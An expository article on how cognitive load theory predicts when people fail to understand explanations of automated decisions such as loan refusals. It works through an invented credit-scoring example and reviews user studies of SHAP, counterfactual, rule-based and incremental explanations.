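# How cognitive load theory applies to people reading explanations of automated decisions

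## Cognitive load theory and the explanation of a decision

Cognitive load theory comes from instructional design, the study of how to arrange teaching material. According to the theory, people can think about only a few new things at once, so they can't follow material that requires more, however willing they are. John Sweller first stated the theory in full in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), where he argued that students who hunt for the answer to a conventional problem use up capacity they need for learning. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (1998) set out the version with three kinds of load.

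Lenders, hospitals and other institutions use software to score loan applications or flag medical scans, and people often receive an explanation of the result. An explanation here means anything a person reads or sees about why an automated system reached a particular decision. Someone reading one is in roughly the position of a student with a page of unfamiliar material, so cognitive load theory should help predict when readers will fail to understand it. However, *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability* (2024) argued that nobody had yet applied the theory comprehensively to machine learning, and pointed to a long survey of interpretability methods in which the words "cognition" and "cognitive" never appear.

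### Working memory and schemas

Working memory is the small, short-lived store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. Its capacity depends on what counts as an item and on what the person has to do with the items. Sweller and colleagues adopted the psychologist George Miller's 1956 figure of about seven items, but added that people can probably deal with only two or three when they have to compare or organise the items as well as remember them.

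Later estimates of how many items people can simply hold in memory are lower than seven. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put the limit at about three or four items or well-learned chunks. A chunk is several items that memory treats as one, like the letters of "IBM". In one earlier experiment they describe, participants who were prevented from silently rehearsing lists of words recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a pair they had learned beforehand. These figures come from memory tests with words, colours and shapes, so they should not be used as a quota of facts for a refusal letter, particularly as the reader can look at the letter again.

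The limits also apply only to new information. A schema is an organised piece of knowledge in long-term memory that lets a person handle many details as one unit. Sweller and colleagues give the example of "restaurant", an idea that includes food, money, furniture and much else, which an adult can hold in mind without effort.

Much of the evidence for schemas comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters put most of the pieces back correctly, while weaker players placed far fewer. William Chase and Herbert Simon then found that the difference vanished when the pieces were arranged randomly, which suggests that the masters had no larger working memory than weaker players. They recognised configurations they had seen before. A loan officer who has read thousands of files may likewise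 see "heavy debt, recent missed payments" as one familiar pattern, while a first-time applicant sees two separate facts and wonders how they relate.

### Element interactivity

In cognitive load theory, the amount of information matters less than how much its parts depend on one another. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) defines an element as a concept or procedure that a person needs to learn, and element interactivity as the number of elements the person must consider together because each affects the meaning of the others.

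Chemical symbols have almost no element interactivity. A student can learn that Fe stands for iron without thinking about copper, so learning the whole periodic table takes a long time but is not complex. The step in algebra from a/b = c to a = cb has more interactivity. To see why it works, a student has to keep in mind both that multiplying each side by b preserves the equality and that b/b on the left cancels to 1. Some students memorise that "the b moves to the right", which gives correct answers and takes little effort, but they have not understood the step.

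Sweller and colleagues reserve the word "understanding" for material whose elements interact, and say that a person understands it when they can hold all those elements in working memory at once. This definition lets the theory apply to a bank's letter refusing credit as well as to classroom learning. The applicant needs to hold a few connected facts in mind long enough to see why the bank refused, but doesn't need to master credit scoring for later use. Still, most of the research behind the theory concerns learning, and applying it to a letter that somebody reads once is an assumption that needs its own tests.

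### The three loads

Intrinsic load is the demand that comes from the content itself, given what the reader already knows. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* (Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert, 2017) gives the example of repeating unrelated foreign words, which imposes little intrinsic load, and building grammatical sentences out of them, which imposes more. The same page can hold a dozen interacting elements for a novice and one or two for an expert, so working out a text's intrinsic load requires knowing what its reader already knows.

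Extraneous load is the demand on working memory that comes from how the material is presented. A reader who has to search for the relevant number, or match a chart to a paragraph on another page, uses working memory on the layout without understanding the content any better. Germane load, in the 1998 version of the theory, is the effort a reader puts into building understanding, for example by taking notes, making up a mnemonic or explaining the material to a friend.

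The classic claim is that the loads add up and that the total has to fit:

intrinsic load + extraneous load + germane load ≤ working memory capacity

The harm a bad layout does depends on the content it presents. Readers can cope with a clumsy page when the content is simple, but when the content already nearly fills working memory, the same clumsiness may push the total load over the limit. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas thought this combination could be "fatal to learning". They later revised their account of germane load (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019), which they now treat as the working memory devoted to intrinsic load rather than as an addition to the total. Intrinsic and extraneous load still add together, and *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* is one recent paper that restates this claim.

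The formula is less exact than it looks because neither the loads nor the capacity has an agreed unit. The most common instruments, a single rating of mental effort and the six-part NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, do not separate the loads. It is safest to read the inequality as meaning only that increasing any term on the left will eventually reduce understanding.

### A refused loan, explained in several ways

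The following case is invented. A lender's software gives every applicant a score, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 60 points. The average applicant scores 64. One applicant differs from that average on five factors, and the lender refuses the loan:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 64 |
| Income | +3 |
| Existing debt | −9 |
| Missed payments | −7 |
| Time in job | +2 |
| Length of credit history | −1 |
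| **This applicant's score** | **52** |
| Score needed for approval | 60 |

The table is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a weight showing how far it pushed the decision one way or the other. A well-known method for producing such weights is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced. SHAP starts from a base value, the output one would expect from the model without knowing anything about the case, and shares out the distance between that and the actual output:

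output = base value + weight of feature 1 + weight of feature 2 + … + weight of feature *n*

For the invented applicant, this is 52 = 64 + 3 − 9 − 7 + 2 − 1. The weights are exact here because the imaginary lender only adds points. Exact SHAP values for a complicated model are hard to compute, so in practice software approximates them.

A counterfactual explanation gives what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The standard account is Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose own example is a person with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan on £45,000. In general form, the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal version makes the smallest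 change that does the job. For the invented applicant it could run:

> The lender refused your loan because you scored 52 points and needed 60. If your existing debt had lowered your score by 1 point instead of 9, and nothing else had changed, you would have scored 60 and the lender would have approved the loan.

(A real letter would have to turn those 8 points into a sum of money.) The counterfactual is far less to take in than the table, but it leaves out the 7 points for missed payments. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, worry that an applicant can come away with useful advice and never learn what else counted heavily against them. An applicant who wants to know whether a clean payment record would have been enough can work out from the table that it would not, since 52 + 7 is 59. The counterfactual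 doesn't include the information they need to work this out, however much working memory they have to spare. An experiment that compares the two forms therefore changes the content as well as the presentation, and a difference in the results could come from either.

A full list sets out every factor that went into the decision. With five factors that is harmless, but Barocas and colleagues point out that real models can use a very large number, and that suggesting a change to each would overwhelm the reader. Under US credit law, as they described it in 2019, lenders must give only the "principal reasons" for a refusal, in practice no more than four. One officially suggested way to pick them is to find the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average for all applicants, which would put debt first here and missed payments second. But the notice can be so terse that it gives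 "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

A rule gives conditions that together produce the decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under EU data protection law, showed a credit decision as five conditions joined by "and", the first being a checking-account value of at most 0.16. A rule for the invented lender might be: refuse if debt subtracts 9 points or more, missed payments subtract 7 or more, and the other three factors together add fewer than 12. This rule is correct, but most people would have to read it twice.

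An explanation by similar case describes another person, for example an applicant with similar debts and missed payments whom the lender also turned down. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani, Lin and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations that mention only a few shared features from those that go through all of them. They also distinguish the counterfactual from two other kinds of contrast, one comparing the applicant with a person who got the opposite result and the other comparing the applicant with their own past.

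### Two kinds of reader

Who reads the explanation matters as much as its form. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, call the people whom a decision directly affects decision subjects. The loan applicant is one, and so is a patient whose insurer uses software to turn down a treatment. Others work alongside a system and make the decision with its help, such as a doctor with a flagged scan or a bank employee with a recommended refusal. A clear name for this second reader is the assisted decision-maker. (There are finer divisions. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) also counts developers and validators, who need explanations in order to build and check the system.)

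Decision subjects and assisted decision-makers read explanations for different purposes. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation might help a decision subject understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. The counterfactual above serves the third purpose well but the first only in part. An assisted decision-maker has to judge whether to follow the system in this case, and risks overreliance, which means accepting the output when it is wrong. They may also have many cases to get through.

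User studies tend to cast people either as decision-makers assisted by an AI or as the subjects of a decision. Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) were decision-makers. They judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy from profiles of 11 features each, and could consult an AI assistant's explanations. Ahn and colleagues wrote scenarios about decision subjects, including one in which a retired woman of 67 asks a chatbot why her bank refused her a loan to renovate her home. A result from the first kind of study may not hold for the second, because the two groups of readers differ in what they already know, and so the same sentence has a different intrinsic load for each. Mansi and colleagues add that designers are likely to tailor explanations to the decision-maker, in which case the applicant gets a text meant for someone with different schemas.

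### When an explanation should fail

The theory's basic prediction is that an explanation fails when its content and presentation together demand more than the particular reader can hold in mind. Stated this way, the prediction is too easy to confirm, because anyone can blame a misunderstanding on overload afterwards. Klepsch and colleagues warn of the same circular reasoning in educational research, where people have inferred the kind of load from poor results. A fair test has to vary the load in advance and check understanding with questions that have right answers, because readers who say they have understood may not have.

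The loan example can supply such a test. One group of first-time applicants reads the table above on a single page. A second group reads the five weights and the score on one page and the 60-point threshold on the next. Both groups answer the question about missed payments, which requires combining the score of 52, the 7 points and the threshold. More people in the second group should get it wrong. Two further groups read only the score and the threshold, on one page or on two, and work out how many points the applicant fell short. Here the split should do little harm, because two numbers leave working memory to spare. If nobody struggles in any group, the material was too easy to test the claim. If the split does as much harm with two numbers as with the full table, the result would count against the idea that the loads add up and matter only near the limit of working memory.

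## Intrinsic load, or how much must be held in mind at once

In the loan experiment just described, someone must decide which explanation demands more of its reader before anyone reads them. Under cognitive load theory, an analyst can assess the intrinsic part of that demand by counting the elements a reader must consider together. More elements mean a higher intrinsic load.

### Counting the elements in a refusal

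An analyst can count interacting elements only for a specific question, because readers use different parts of an explanation for different purposes. The analyst picks one question, lists every piece of information needed to answer it, and crosses out whatever the reader can deal with separately and then forget. The remaining pieces are the interacting elements.

To answer the question about a clean payment record from the attribution table, the reader must hold three items in mind: the score, the 7 points for missed payments and the threshold. Working out how the lender arrived at 52 involves seven numbers, but the reader can add the weights one at a time and needs only the running total and the next weight at any moment. Element interactivity is therefore fairly low, even though the table is long.

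The counterfactual instead describes what would have got the applicant the loan. The reader again has to hold three elements in mind: the new debt figure, the condition that nothing else changes, and the approval. Checking the claim takes more work, because the reader has to see that going from 9 points to 1 gains 8, and that 8 is also the gap between 52 and 60.

The rule was to refuse the loan if debt subtracts 9 points or more, missed payments subtract 7 or more, and the other three factors together add fewer than 12. It has four elements, three conditions and an outcome. A reader can check the conditions one by one, which helps, although the third requires a small sum first (3 + 2 − 1 = 4). To see where the 12 comes from, they need five numbers, 64 − 9 − 7 + 12 = 60, and two of those, 64 and 60, are not in the rule. The rule also covers only one set of conditions for refusal. With a clean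 payment record it would no longer apply, but the score would have been 59, which is still too low. A reader who sees only the rule might conclude that the lender would have approved the loan.

These counts are judgements. Another analyst might leave out "nothing else changes", reasoning that everyone assumes it. The counts also apply only to a reader who is new to credit scoring.

### When one factor depends on another

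Now suppose the lender changes one line of its software. Missed payments cost 7 points only while debt is high, and otherwise they cost 2. This applicant's debt is high, so the table of points looks exactly as it did before and the score is still 52. The difference appears when debt falls from 9 points to 1, as the counterfactual suggested:

without the interaction: 64 + 3 − 1 − 7 + 2 − 1 = 60

with the interaction: 64 + 3 − 1 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 65

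The cut in debt adds 8 points directly and another 5 by reducing the penalty for missed payments. Under the old software, a reader working out the effect of the cut combined the score, the gain of 8 and the threshold. Now they also need to know whether the new debt still counts as high, and the two possible penalties for missed payments. They must hold six items in mind instead of three, although there are still only five factors, because the penalty for missed payments now depends on the debt.

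The number of elements doesn't rise for every question. Working out whether a clean payment record would have been enough still takes three, because debt stays high throughout and 52 + 7 is still 59. Following the old counterfactual's advice would still get the applicant the loan, but the score it gives is wrong and it recommends more than necessary. Recovering 3 points on debt would be enough (52 + 3 + 5 = 60), provided that a debt that takes off 6 points no longer counts as high.

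Ratings of credit explanations fit this distinction between more items and more interaction. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, had 280 people rate explanations that mentioned one, two or three features. Plain explanations of the form "because X, the prediction is P" were rated more understandable with each added feature. Explanations of the form "even if X were different, but Y were different, the prediction is still P" were rated less understandable. Readers can understand an extra item in a list separately, but an extra item in a nested conditional affects how they interpret the rest. The results are preliminary and concern only perceived understanding, because participants did not have to answer questions about the model.

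### What a lower count costs

A designer who wants to lower the intrinsic load has to change what the explanation covers, teach the reader something beforehand, or present the content in parts, because no layout can remove the link between debt and missed payments.

The easiest change is to write only "missed payments lower your score by 7 points". This brings the count back to three, but the reader now predicts a score of 60 where the software would give 65. Sometimes the reader will also predict the wrong decision. If debt fell to 4 points, and 4 no longer counted as high, the simple version would give 57 and a refusal, while the real score would be 62 and the lender would approve the loan. Researchers would call the simple version less faithful, because it matches the model's actual behaviour less closely.

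Teaching the reader beforehand leaves the explanation complete. A reader who has already learned how debt affects missed payments can treat the pair as one unit. But teaching takes time and requires a teacher, so it is a poor option for an applicant who will read one letter. If the teacher simplifies the model, the lesson can also be unfaithful to it.

A sequenced letter would give the five weights first and the exception afterwards. The whole letter is faithful, but an applicant who stops after the first part is left with the false version. Those who read on still have to put the parts together, though by then the first part may be familiar enough to take up less working memory.

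### A transparent model that is still unreadable

One way to avoid this trade would be to build models simple enough for people to read directly. *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability* (Fox and Rey, 2024) examines a promising candidate, algebraic machine learning. Its example predicts signs of depression from the way a person walks, using measurements such as head posture, walking speed and arm swing. The model has only three layers: inputs, "atoms" and outputs. An atom is a small set of conditions, such as walking too fast or moving the head up and down too little. It counts as present if the person meets at least one of them. The model bases its prediction on how many atoms are present.

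Anyone can inspect any atom, so the model is transparent in the ordinary sense. But a finished model can have thousands of atoms, and Fox and Rey's diagram of fewer than 30 is unreadable even when enlarged.

They attribute this to high element interactivity. The number of atoms alone wouldn't justify that, but the atoms do interact. To work out what would happen if the person walked more slowly, a reader has to consider every atom that includes walking speed. In each one, the change makes a difference only if the person meets none of that atom's other conditions. This is the same kind of dependence as the one between debt and missed payments, repeated many times.

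To cut the number of elements, Fox and Rey used the atoms to build a decision tree, a chart that leads the reader through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree is far smaller but still hard to read. One of its boxes concerns an atom that is present when head posture is at most 1.21, head posture is above 1.22, or right stride height is above −0.7. A careful reader could work through these conditions, but most people would give up before seeing that the atom is absent only when head posture is between 1.21 and 1.22 and right stride height is −0.7 or lower.

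The tree is also now a simpler stand-in for the model, built afterwards. People usually resort to such post hoc explanations when they cannot see inside a model at all. Fox and Rey mention that even people with a background in computer science were confused about what the model could produce, but they ran no experiment, so they argue from the theory without testing it.

### Counting the pieces of a chart

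Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to put numbers on such counts in *COGAM*. They worked with generalised additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. A model of house prices might have one curve for the number of rooms and another for the student-teacher ratio in local schools. A sparse linear model is simpler. It keeps only some of the inputs and gives each a single weight, which can be shown in a bar chart. COGAM combines the two, using curves for some inputs and bars for others.

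As their unit, Abdul and colleagues chose the visual chunk, a stretch of curve between two turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. Their formula for the load of a whole display was:

load ∝ chunks in curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

To find α and β, they showed 305 people one of 27 displays with 4, 8 or 12 inputs, warned them that it would disappear, and timed how long they studied it. The fitted equation explained 34% of the variance in the logarithm of reading time. Each straight-line graph added 0.071 to that logarithm, each bar 0.048 and each chunk of curve 0.039.

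These figures are less reliable than they look. In the original equation, each extra curve lengthened reading time (by 0.385) but each extra chunk shortened it (by 0.073). The number of chunks per curve hardly varied, so Abdul and colleagues merged the two terms into one positive figure. This is reasonable for estimating the load of similar displays, but the data don't show that a more winding curve takes longer to read. The published value of β, 0.686, also seems to be a mistake. The formula gives 0.048 divided by 0.039, or about 1.23, whereas 0.686 is roughly the figure for a bar divided by the figure for a straight-line graph. If so, a bar takes more reading time than a chunk of curve, although the published value implies that it takes less.

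In the main study, 398 people learned how a model predicted house prices from a bar chart, a COGAM display or a full set of curves. They read the bar chart and the COGAM display faster than the curves, and recalled them better. Ratings of mental effort did not differ between the three formats, and averaged 5.77 on a seven-point scale.

The participants then saw their display again and answered questions about how much the price would change if an input went from one value to another. Here the order reversed. The bar chart produced the largest errors, COGAM came in between, and the full curves produced the smallest. One participant who had the COGAM display complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math". With a curve, a reader can look up two heights and compare them. With a bar, they have to multiply the weight by the change in their head. The number of visual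 chunks may therefore be a fair guide to how hard a display is to memorise, but a poor guide to how hard it is to use. (All of this applies to people who are good with charts, since only about one in five of those who attempted the study passed the entry test.)

Four years later, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked whether chunks were the best thing to count. They generated 1,120 curves from 20 real datasets, chose 144 of them, and removed the labels and context so that only the shape remained. Then 57 people rated the curves on a nine-point scale of mental effort. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning local high and low points:

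predicted rating = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Under this formula, the first kink adds almost a full point to the rating, while the twelfth adds about a tenth of a point. The formula explains 86.4% of the variance, compared with 73.2% without the logarithm.

The 86.4% is for ratings averaged across at least 12 people per curve. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between raters, so the formula would predict one person's rating less well. There is also little reason to prefer kinks to chunks, which explained 85.7%. By Kruschel and colleagues' definitions, the two counts should differ by about one, and the gap in results probably comes from how their software detects turning points. When people had to choose the more demanding of two curves, the length of the line matched their choices most often (78.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for kinks). However, a preliminary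 analysis found that more people misread values on curves with higher predicted load, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than opinion.

### The usual case first, then the exception

COGAM and the kinks study both treat an explanation as a single display with a fixed load. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) started with a simple explanation and added detail only where a case required it. Their AI system predicted house prices from four features: bathrooms, living area, building grade and age. For a house under 2,500 square feet, the explanation gave one weight per feature, including $95,000 for every thousand square feet. For a larger house, it kept those weights and added a second column of corrections, such as another $120,000 per thousand square feet. The training method penalised corrections to keep as many as possible at zero. In the loan example, the second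 column would have a single entry, which would give back 5 points on missed payments once debt is no longer high.

They compared this with three alternatives, and first measured how far each explanation's price fell from the AI's price on average:

| Explanation | What the reader gets | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One set of weights for every house | $68,400 |
| Subglobal | Separate sets for smaller and larger houses | $48,500 |
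| Incremental | One set, plus corrections for larger houses | $53,800 |
| Local | A new set for each house | $32,400 |

The incremental version thus gives up about $5,000 of faithfulness against the two separate sets, in return for fewer numbers to remember.

In the user study, 160 people each worked through 30 houses with one kind of explanation. Before seeing the explanation for a house, they estimated the AI's price from what they had learned so far. Those with global or incremental explanations took about 47 seconds, and the others about 56. But people with global explanations were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups combined. On the larger houses, incremental and subglobal explanations also led to better estimates than local ones. The weights in local explanations changed from house to house, so people learned little they could use on the next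 house.

Global explanations were quick but misleading, while local ones were faithful but hard to learn from. The incremental version largely avoided both problems. Its main advantage over two separate sets of weights was speed, since the two groups were about equally accurate and did not differ significantly in recall. Ratings of helpfulness and ease did not differ between any of the groups. The study also only partly tests presenting material in sequence, because participants saw a random mix of smaller and larger houses and so did not master the usual case before meeting the exceptions.

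### Rules, weights and what people remember

Lim, a co-author of COGAM and *Incremental XAI*, later helped model the reader's memory in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). In this model, each remembered fact is a chunk that a person may or may not retrieve, which is a different unit from the visual chunk. A weight takes one chunk, linking a feature to its number. A rule in a decision tree takes several, because the person has to remember which feature each question concerns, the cut-off value, where each answer leads, and the final verdicts. By this count, a full tree with two levels of questions takes 16 chunks, while an explanation with three weights takes three, or four with the starting value.

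The scheme implies that rules should be harder to remember than weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 340 people to predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms with six attributes each. Each person was given rules, weights or a mixture of the two, and did part of the task with this explanation in view and part from memory. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. People given rules got 78.7% right on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine with the rules in view, but 63.9% on both from memory. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

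Weights were not better overall, however. With the explanation in view, rules did better than weights on mushrooms (78.7% to 65.6%), probably because the mushroom features relate to the answer in less regular ways and the tree was slightly smaller. On wine, weights did better when people worked from memory (72.3% to 63.9%). They also did better when people had to change one attribute so that the AI would give the other answer, though neither group did well (43.6% to 26.8%).

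Half of the design compared simpler explanations, with three weights or two levels of questions, to more complex ones with six weights or three levels. The added complexity made no significant difference. This is a problem for the idea of counting elements, because on a straightforward reading of the theory, doubling the number of weights should have worsened the results.

Earlier interviews with 24 students suggest why it may not have. Instead of doing the full calculation, many of them looked at the two or three attributes that seemed to matter most, or remembered only which ones pushed the answer up or down. People who read this way lower the load by ignoring elements, but they are less accurate when the case is close. An analyst's count describes what a complete answer requires, which may be more than readers try to hold in mind.

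### Merging details and deleting them

A designer can also reduce the detail in an explanation in advance. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) compares two ways of doing this in explanations made of logical rules. Clustering merges details that lead to the same result. If a flower needs water whether it grows in water or in mud, the explanation can treat "water or mud" as one condition. Removal deletes a detail that makes no difference, such as spiky leaves when every flower under consideration has them.

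Both are faithful only within limits. Saribatur and colleagues require the simplified rules to give the same answers as the originals for every case in a fixed set. A case outside that set, such as a smooth-leaved flower found later, could get the wrong answer. The loan rule already contains something like a cluster, "the other three factors together", which is faithful for every applicant because the rule simply adds the three factors.

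In the experiment, 99 people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they studied two examples with explanations, then judged six new cases without explanations. One group had the full explanations, one had clustering, one had removal and one had both. People who had clustering, with or without removal, made fewer errors than those who had the full explanations. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

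The paper's summary adds that removal reduced cognitive effort, measured by answering time. The evidence for this is limited, because only the group with both changes was significantly faster than the group with full explanations. The combined group was also faster than the group with clustering alone, which suggests that removal contributed. The removal-only group had just 15 people, compared with 44 in the combined group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of removal alone. The test cases also all came from the set for which the simplifications were safe, so the experiment shows the benefit of a lower count but not the loss of faithfulness.

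### Does a kink belong to the content or the drawing?

Chunks and kinks don't measure intrinsic load alone. Sweller (2010), in *Element Interactivity and Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, suggested that element interactivity underlies extraneous load as well. A reader who has to match five coloured lines to a legend is also dealing with interacting elements, but a better drawing would remove them.

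A straight-line graph and a bar can both show that each extra unit adds a fixed amount to the price. COGAM reports that the graph added 0.071 to the logarithm of reading time, while the bar added 0.048. Since the content is the same, the difference must come from how it is drawn.

Kinks are harder to classify as intrinsic or extraneous load. Kruschel and colleagues show three curves for the same feature of the same dataset, with 6, 4 and 50 kinks, each produced by a different method of fitting the model. If a reader wants to know how the third model behaves, the 50 kinks are part of what they need to learn, and smoothing them out would make the chart unfaithful. But most of those kinks are probably noise from the fitting method, and they only get in the way of a reader who wants to know how the feature relates to the outcome in the real world.

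A kink count can also miss intrinsic load. With the original software, a plot of the loan applicant's score against the points they lose for debt is a straight line. With the interaction, the line jumps by 5 points where debt stops being high. Neither line has a local high or low point, so the formula predicts a rating of 1.72 for both, although the interaction raised the number of elements from three to six.

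The abstraction experiments raise the same difficulty with words instead of charts. Saribatur and colleagues call the load of full logical explanations extraneous, but deleting a condition changes what the explanation covers, which would make the load intrinsic. A reader who only wants to classify the cases at hand doesn't need a condition that all of them meet, so the label makes sense for that reader. It makes less sense for a reader who wants to know the system's actual rule.

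To separate the loads, an experiment would have to hold one steady, for example by giving people the same curve as a chart and as a sentence, or two different rules in the same layout. It would also need ratings that distinguish the two loads. Abdul et al. and Kruschel et al. each used a single rating of mental effort, and the other experiments relied mainly on answering times, recall and correct answers.

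## Extraneous load, or what the presentation adds

Unlike intrinsic load, extraneous load can be reduced without changing what the reader learns. Presentation can add to it in several ways, such as splitting the loan figures across two pages. A designer needs to know which one is causing the problem, because fixing one can make another worse.

### Split attention

Split attention occurs when a reader needs two sources of information to understand something and the sources are in different places. The reader has to hold part of one in working memory while searching for the matching part of the other.

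Suppose the lender replaces the attribution table with a bar chart in five colours and puts the key at the bottom of the letter. An applicant who wants to know which factor lowered their score most has to find the longest bar below zero, remember that it is orange, look at the key to learn that orange means existing debt, and return to the bar to read its value. To answer the question about missed payments, they have to use the key while also keeping the score and the threshold in mind. If each bar were labelled with its factor, they wouldn't need the key.

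In 1991 Paul Chandler and John Sweller reported six experiments on this problem, using teaching materials from electrical engineering and biology. One ran for three months in an industrial training setting, where trainees did better with instructions that combined the text and the diagram than with the conventional layout, which separated them.

Later work found similar extra load on screens. *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026) describes an experiment in which viewers had a higher cognitive load when the video of the instructor was separate from the slides. It also divides a viewer's search into two steps, finding the right region of the slide and then the right item within it. In *VizPilot* (2026), people learning to read complicated charts complained that with a separate text they had to "constantly wander through the pictures and text". They found it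 less effort when the system highlighted each part of the chart as the text referred to it.

Zooming in can cause the same problem. Fox and Rey enlarged part of their crowded diagram to make it legible, and noted that a reader who can see only one part at a time must divide their attention between several views.

### Redundancy

Cognitive load theory predicts that adding a table and a paragraph that repeat what a confusing chart shows can do harm. Fox and Rey distinguish this redundancy from split attention by whether each source makes sense alone. A chart doesn't make sense without its key, so the reader needs both. When a chart, a table and a paragraph all give the same five weights, each makes sense alone, and the reader spends effort on the same information three times.

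An applicant who has understood the table still has to read the paragraph to find out that it adds nothing. They have to work out whether "your borrowing reduced your score by nine points" is the same fact as "existing debt −9" or a second penalty.

Chandler and Sweller also found that explanatory text that learners didn't need, such as a commentary on a diagram that was clear without it, could harm learning even when it was inside the diagram. So moving text next to a chart helps only if the reader needs one to understand the other. Otherwise, it is better to delete one of them.

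Words and pictures can work well together, but text is redundant when it repeats what a picture already shows. Among users of *eXplainMR* (2025), a mixed-reality system for learning heart ultrasound, the more experienced trainees found the detailed text redundant and overwhelming, and preferred subtle visual cues. Novices also got more from labelled images than from written instructions to obtain or avoid certain structures, because both gave the same information. Text did help when it added something. One trainee explained that a reminder that the right ventricle is lower than the right atrium could help them work out which way to move the probe.

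### Interesting details that don't matter

A reader can also use working memory on material irrelevant to the decision. In 1998 Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer reported four experiments in which students read about how lightning forms. Students whose text included entertaining but irrelevant details recalled fewer of the main ideas and came up with fewer solutions to problems that required those ideas.

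Harp and Mayer thought the details did harm by leading readers to organise what came next with the wrong schema, not by taking up room in working memory. They inferred this because the details did more harm at the beginning of the text than at the end. If they were right, this effect is only partly due to load.

The loan letter could go wrong in the same way if it opened by mentioning that the people who built the scoring software used to work in fraud detection. That detail may be true and mildly interesting, but it has nothing to do with the refusal. An applicant who reads it first may take the rest of the letter as an accusation, and the 7 points for missed payments as a sign that the bank thinks they are dishonest. A first-time applicant would find the detail hard to ignore because they don't yet know what matters.

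### Ambiguous terms and notation

A reader who notices that a term could mean two things has to keep both meanings in mind until something rules one out. Fox and Rey count this as extraneous load, whether the ambiguity is in a word, a sentence, a colour or a layout. Their teaching example is an unclear explanation of the notation in an equation. They offer examples of this effect but no experimental results.

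Fox and Rey's own decision tree gives a good example of extraneous load. Its top box is labelled "(headPosture > 1.18) ≤ 0.5". The part in brackets is an atom, which has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so "≤ 0.5" is a roundabout way of writing "absent". Software that draws such trees usually puts the branch for a true statement on the left, which here would mean going left when the atom is absent. Fox and Rey tell the reader to go left when it is present. Either their tree reverses the usual layout or they have misread it, and the label doesn't show which.

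In the loan table, "Missed payments −7" could look like seven missed payments, and "Time in job +2" like two years in the job. The column heading "Points" prevents this if the designer doesn't drop it to save space. An applicant who notices both readings has to work out which is right, but one who notices only the wrong reading does no extra work. They finish quickly, find the letter easy, and believe the lender has recorded seven missed payments. A rating of mental effort would not detect this misreading, but a question with a right answer would.

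### Predicting the load of SHAP, LIME and CIU

Fox and Rey used split attention and redundancy to compare three kinds of explanation that software can produce for an image. SHAP divides the model's output among the inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model that is roughly accurate near that one case. CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility) estimates how much each feature matters in the present context and how favourable its current value is to a given result.

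The researchers compared one example each of SHAP, LIME and CIU explanations. In the SHAP example, the reader had to attend at once to an image, two related diagrams and a wide scale running from negative to positive values. The researchers judged that this split attention far more than the other two examples did. The LIME example repeated the original image with markings on top, which they considered redundant. The CIU example had neither fault to the same degree, so the theory would predict that CIU explanations work best.

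The examples came from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič et al., 2021), which had already reported a user study. The researchers recruited 60 people from a university, none for their medical expertise, and showed each kind of explanation to 20 of them. Participants judged whether 16 images from inside the gut showed bleeding, first without explanations and then with them. They also judged whether the explanation was correct in 12 further cases.

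| Average per person | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to complete the study | 15.57 | 23.18 | 16.30 |
| Correct judgements with explanations (out of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations correctly judged right or wrong (out of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |

People with SHAP explanations took significantly longer than people with LIME (p = 0.011) or CIU (p = 0.017), as Fox and Rey would expect. People with CIU were better at spotting bleeding than those with LIME or SHAP, and better at judging explanations than those with SHAP, but none of these differences was significant.

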